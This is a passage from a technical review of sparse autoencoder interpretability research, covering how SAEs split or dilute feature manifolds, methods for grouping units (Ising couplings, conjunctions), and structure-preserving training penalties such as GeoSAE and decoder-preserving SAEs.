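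The months example shows that the definition of capture is too strict for codes without negative values. The four-unit code with $k = 2$ is ideal, but any two of its units account for only half of the circle's variance, because each is zero on the opposite side. Covering the circle takes all four. So finding up to twice as many units as dimensions does not show that an SAE has split a manifold into pieces.

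To test their account, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained top-$k$ SAEs with 512 units at nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25 and measured how much of each manifold a few units could reconstruct. This reconstruction was best near $k = 4$. At lower values, unrelated manifolds shared units, and at higher values, many redundant units were active on each point.

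The optimum near four is lower than expected from the geometry. The manifolds span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten active units. On the second measure, groups of units that were active together matched the true manifolds most clearly at $k$ between about 8 and 16, which is consistent with the number of dimensions. On both measures, the manifolds are harder to find when $k$ is well above or below its best value.

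The researchers also trained SAEs of five types (L1, JumpReLU, top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, mostly with 64 to 256 active units. The main analysis covers only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, the researchers added units one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving until the group had many more units than the manifold had dimensions. They conclude that the SAEs dilute the manifolds. The units' non-negative values could explain a group with twice as many units as dimensions, but the researchers report that diluted groups often have ten times as many.

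This curve is an average over manifolds and types of SAE, so it can't show whether soft or hard sparsity does better. The differences they report between types come from plots. Around the circle of weekdays, top-k units were active in wedges and L1 units had straight boundaries, as expected from Hindupur and colleagues' analysis. For years, most SAEs, whatever their type, had some units that tracked the last digit and others that tracked the decade. 1987 then shares one unit with 1997 and another with 1983, so its neighbours in the code depend on how people write dates as well as on time.

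Bhalla and colleagues then compared the units of different SAEs. Their dictionary directions matched poorly, and their activations on random text matched only slightly better, but their activations on inputs from a single manifold matched closely. Two SAEs can divide a circle at different places and still represent the same circle, so a dictionary that changes from one training run to the next may preserve the same structure.

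### Recovering structure from groups

When two inputs have identical codes, as January and March did, no later analysis can separate them. When the codes differ but share no units, the relation may be recoverable, provided that one can find the units that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets. They set $s_i$ to 1 if unit $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit

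$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Bigr).$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each unit is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two units after controlling for all the others. It is positive for units that tend to be active together and negative for units that exclude each other. A strong link of either sign can mean that two units belong to the same manifold. The couplings are mostly positive under capture and mostly negative under shattering. They are mixed under dilution, which makes the groups of units that share a manifold hardest to find in that case.

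The directions alone are a poor guide to these groups. In the four-unit dictionary, the February unit is perpendicular to the May unit and opposite to the August unit, although all of them describe the month. A test with nine units from Llama, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, supported this. Couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did the simpler measure of how often one unit is active when another is. Cosine similarity between directions and correlation between activation strengths both failed. The test is small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the nine units. The result is consistent with that of Li and colleagues, whose groups covered whole genres of text, because directions can show that two units both belong to scientific papers without showing that they cover adjacent parts of one scale.

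On a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 64$, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political leaning without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are. Projecting the model's activations onto the span of a group's directions showed the shape of the manifold better than the units' own values did. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call the method an unreliable workaround, because many units respond to more than one manifold.

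Zhang and colleagues combined units in a simpler way, by requiring all the units in a group to be active at once. For an artificial cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU unit had an F1 score of 0.405, and a group of seven had 0.887. With top-k, one unit scored 0.441 and a group of three scored 0.958. On 15 classes of photographs and reviews, the best ReLU score came from a group for 13 classes. Across both rules, however, the best score came from a single top-k unit for 12 of the 15. A top-k unit is active only when its value is among the k largest, so it can be active on a narrower set of inputs than a ReLU unit. This favours hard selection for anyone who reads units one at a time, although these are the best scores over many settings and not a comparison at equal L0.

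Groups of units can't restore every distinction if too few units are active. For a set of overlapping artificial clusters, Zhang and colleagues described each cluster by all the units that were active on every training point in it. At an L0 of about 2, 59% of clusters in ReLU SAEs and 76% in top-k SAEs had the same description as another cluster. At an L0 of about 64, roughly three quarters of the descriptions in both kinds of SAE fit no other cluster in full. The descriptions ignore the values of the active units, which might still separate some of the merged clusters.

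The relations that survive among groups may not be the ones people expect. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 nested pairs of word beginnings, such as *st* and *s*. If the units followed the same hierarchy, the unit for *st* would be active only on some of the tokens that activate the unit for *s*. This held for only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, a single unit was the best match for both beginnings. Weekdays had their own units, but these were often active on tokens where the unit for time was not.

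### Training an SAE to keep structure

Searching for groups after training would matter less if training kept related inputs together. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, added a penalty for this purpose to a top-k SAE. They worked with a vision transformer for brain scans, and their SAE had 1,536 units with $k = 16$. Before training, they linked each scan to its 15 nearest neighbours in the model's dense space. The loss is

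$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,\|a_i - a_j\|^2,$$

where the sum runs over linked scans, $a_i$ is the list of scores for scan $i$ before top-k selection, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for closer neighbours. Because the penalty acts on the scores, it also trains units that top-k doesn't select. The table gives the results for different strengths. AUC measures how well 16 units predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

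| Penalty strength λ | Live units | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 0.737 |
| 0.1 | 161 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 121 | 0.740 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.722 |

The clearest gain is in the number of live units. With only 23, any two scans that each have 16 active units must share at least nine of them, which makes the scans hard to tell apart. Even so, about 90% of units stayed dead at the best setting. The baseline was also trained on reconstruction error alone, without the auxiliary term that usually keeps units in use, so a stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap.

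The gain in prediction is small. The AUC comes from the 16 most frequently active units, and 16 live units chosen at random scored only 0.574, so the additional units contributed little to it directly. The improvement was larger when Nerrise and colleagues applied the SAE to Australian scans without retraining it. The units' typical activation strengths in the two collections had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary SAE.

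A strong penalty is harmful because it does nothing to keep dissimilar scans apart. The penalty is zero if all scans have the same scores, and at λ = 10 only 14 units were alive. A low penalty also doesn't guarantee that neighbours have similar codes, since top-k codes can still jump when scores nearly tie. Nerrise and colleagues don't report neighbour overlap for the codes, so the experiment supports using the penalty to keep units alive and make them stable, but doesn't show how it affects semantic geometry.

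Decoder-preserving SAEs are designed instead to keep information that a simple linear classifier could extract. "Decoder" here means such a classifier, not the part of an SAE that rebuilds activations. Suppose that inputs vary equally in tense and topic, and that an SAE can keep only one. An SAE that keeps tense and one that keeps topic have the same L0 and reconstruction error, but a topic classifier works only on the one that keeps topic.

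The method compares what linear classifiers could predict before and after compression. If the rows of $X$ are the representations of a set of inputs, ridge regression, a standard linear method, turns a list of labels $y$ into the predictions

$$\hat{y} = X(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method avoids large weights. Everything in front of $y$ depends only on the representation. Penalizing changes in that matrix therefore protects predictions for many possible labels at once, and the researcher can give more weight to the kinds of labels that matter.

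On GPT-2 small, this term reduced the distortion of such predictions on new data by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with the same reconstruction error as ordinary SAEs. Running the language model on the reconstructions did not make its average predictions noticeably worse. Only one pair of SAEs was compared for another model, Pythia, and there classifiers that could read only a few units did no better with the term than without it.
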